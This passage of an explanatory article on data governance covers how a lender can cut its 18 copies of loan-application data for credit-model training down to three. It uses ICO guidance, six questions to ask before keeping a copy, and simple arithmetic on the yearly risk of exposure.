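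The last objection is that a fault in a single shared dataset reaches everyone who uses it. DeMers told Greenberg that when all systems use one copy, a record can't appear differently in different places, but that also means a false record looks the same everywhere. When someone relabelled 300 defaulted loans in the production table, the lender could find them only because its April snapshot still had the old labels.

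Sharing may also give more people a way to cause the fault. Under the international standard, applications should be able to create, update and delete shared data in real time, so a badly written marketing tool could change the rows that train the credit model. Central access rules can prevent this by letting the marketing tool read the data but not change it. Old versions help reverse mistakes, but they don't protect against someone who can damage the storage itself. To protect against that, the lender needs at least one copy that the shared system's accounts can't change.

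A leak of one shared table, however, would expose little more about a borrower than a leak of any of the lender's full copies, which each already reveal nearly everything. It would be worse mainly if the lender also moved in data that it now keeps elsewhere, such as fraud investigations.

### Six questions to ask about a copy

The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, accepts that machine learning involves copying and focuses on controlling it. Its *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* tells technical teams to record every movement of personal data and to delete intermediate files as soon as nobody needs them. This guidance and the objections above suggest six questions for anyone who wants to make or keep a copy.

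1. **What is it for?** Someone should be able to name the job or decision that needs the copy. "It might be useful" isn't enough.
2. **Would a view or an old version do?** A view is enough if the user needs current data and the source can handle the queries. A version is enough if the user needs past data and the lender keeps versions for long enough. A backup needs separate storage, so neither will do.
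3. **What are the fewest columns and rows that would work?** The ICO's *Data minimisation and privacy-preserving techniques in AI systems* points out that not all financial and demographic details help to predict credit risk.
4. **Who owns it?** This should be a role that someone will fill after the current holder leaves.
5. **When does it expire?** The storage system should delete the copy on that date unless the owner gives a reason to extend it.
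6. **How will someone check it against its source?** An exact copy can have a signed hash. For a derived copy, someone can rerun the job and compare the results.

If nobody can answer one of these questions, the lender shouldn't make the copy. An existing copy needs more care, because deleting it could break a job that nobody remembers. The lender can first remove everyone's access for a month to find out who still needs the copy.

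The analyst who downloaded all 10 million applications to his laptop wanted to test an idea with a simple script, and a branch of the shared table would probably have been enough. If he had to work offline, he could have used a random sample of 100,000 rows, which is enough for many experiments. With the same 1% yearly chance of exposure, a sample that he deleted after 30 days would have had about a 0.08% chance of leaking, and any given borrower would have had only a 1% chance of being in it.

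Removing names and application numbers from the sample would protect borrowers further, but the lender could then not find a borrower's row to erase it. Replacing each application number with a code that only the data engineers can translate would avoid this problem. The short expiry date also helps, because the file will soon be deleted even if the search misses it.

### Which of the 18 copies remain

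The lender can now ask the same questions about every copy. The answers below assume that it has moved to a lakehouse with branches and keeps a year of versions.

| Copies | Purpose | Decision | Copies left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake file (1) | Input for the cleaning job | Delete each night once the cleaned table passes its checks | 0, except for about two hours a night |
| Warehouse table (1) | Reports and computing features | Keep as the shared cleaned table, without names or contact details | 1 |
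| Feature table (1) | Training and live scoring | Keep, with its old versions | 1 |
| Newest snapshot (1) | Record of what trained the live model | Keep under a separate key until a new model replaces that one | 1 |
| Older snapshots (11) | Repeating past training runs | Replace with versions of the feature table | 0 |
| Copy in the sandbox (1) | Trying out changes | Replace with a branch | 0 |
| Copy on a laptop (1) | Testing an idea | Replace with a branch, or a small sample that expires | 0 |
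| Copy in a vendor's bucket (1) | Testing a fraud model | Have the vendor delete it, and run the vendor's model at the lender | 0, if the vendor deletes it |

This lender would lose little by deleting the lake file, though it is the least obvious copy to delete. Engineers like to keep raw data in case the cleaning code has a bug, but the lender overwrites this file every night, so it never holds more than a day's history, and the engineers could export the table again. A lender that kept dated raw files would lose more by deleting them.

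The cleaned table has more columns than it needs. One feature counts recent applications from the same address, so the cleaning job can replace each address with a code that still shows which applications share an address. Every night, a data engineer's script can compare the number of loans and the total amount lent in the cleaned table with those in the production table.

The newest snapshot is useful even when the feature table keeps its own history, because it is the copy that the shared system can't change and it covers the model making decisions now. If someone damaged the feature table's files, the lender could still repeat the latest training run, though not the earlier ones. A lender that has to explain older credit decisions should back up the whole history instead. Once it had tested that backup, it could do without the separate snapshot.

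With three copies left, and the same invented 1% chance for each, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3.0%

compared with 16.5% for the original 18. The lake file's two hours a night add less than 0.1 percentage points. If the vendor doesn't delete its copy, the figure is 3.9%. Neither total includes backups of the production database, which the original count also left out. One such backup would raise the original figure to 17.4% and the new one to 3.9%, or 4.9% if the vendor also kept its copy.

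The three remaining copies may each be riskier than before, because analysts who used to work on their own files now need access to the shared tables. For this to cancel the whole benefit, each copy's yearly risk *p* would have to satisfy

(1 − *p*)³ = 0.99¹⁸

which gives *p* ≈ 5.9%. The lender would have to make each remaining store almost six times as likely to leak, so it can afford some extra readers, but not a key to the shared tables in everyone's notebook.

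The risk of poisoning hardly changes, because the next model still depends on the lake file, the cleaned table, the feature table and the newest snapshot. The yearly chance that someone alters at least one of them stays near 3.9%. Deleting the lake file each morning does little to reduce this risk, because the file still exists during the two hours when the cleaning job reads it.
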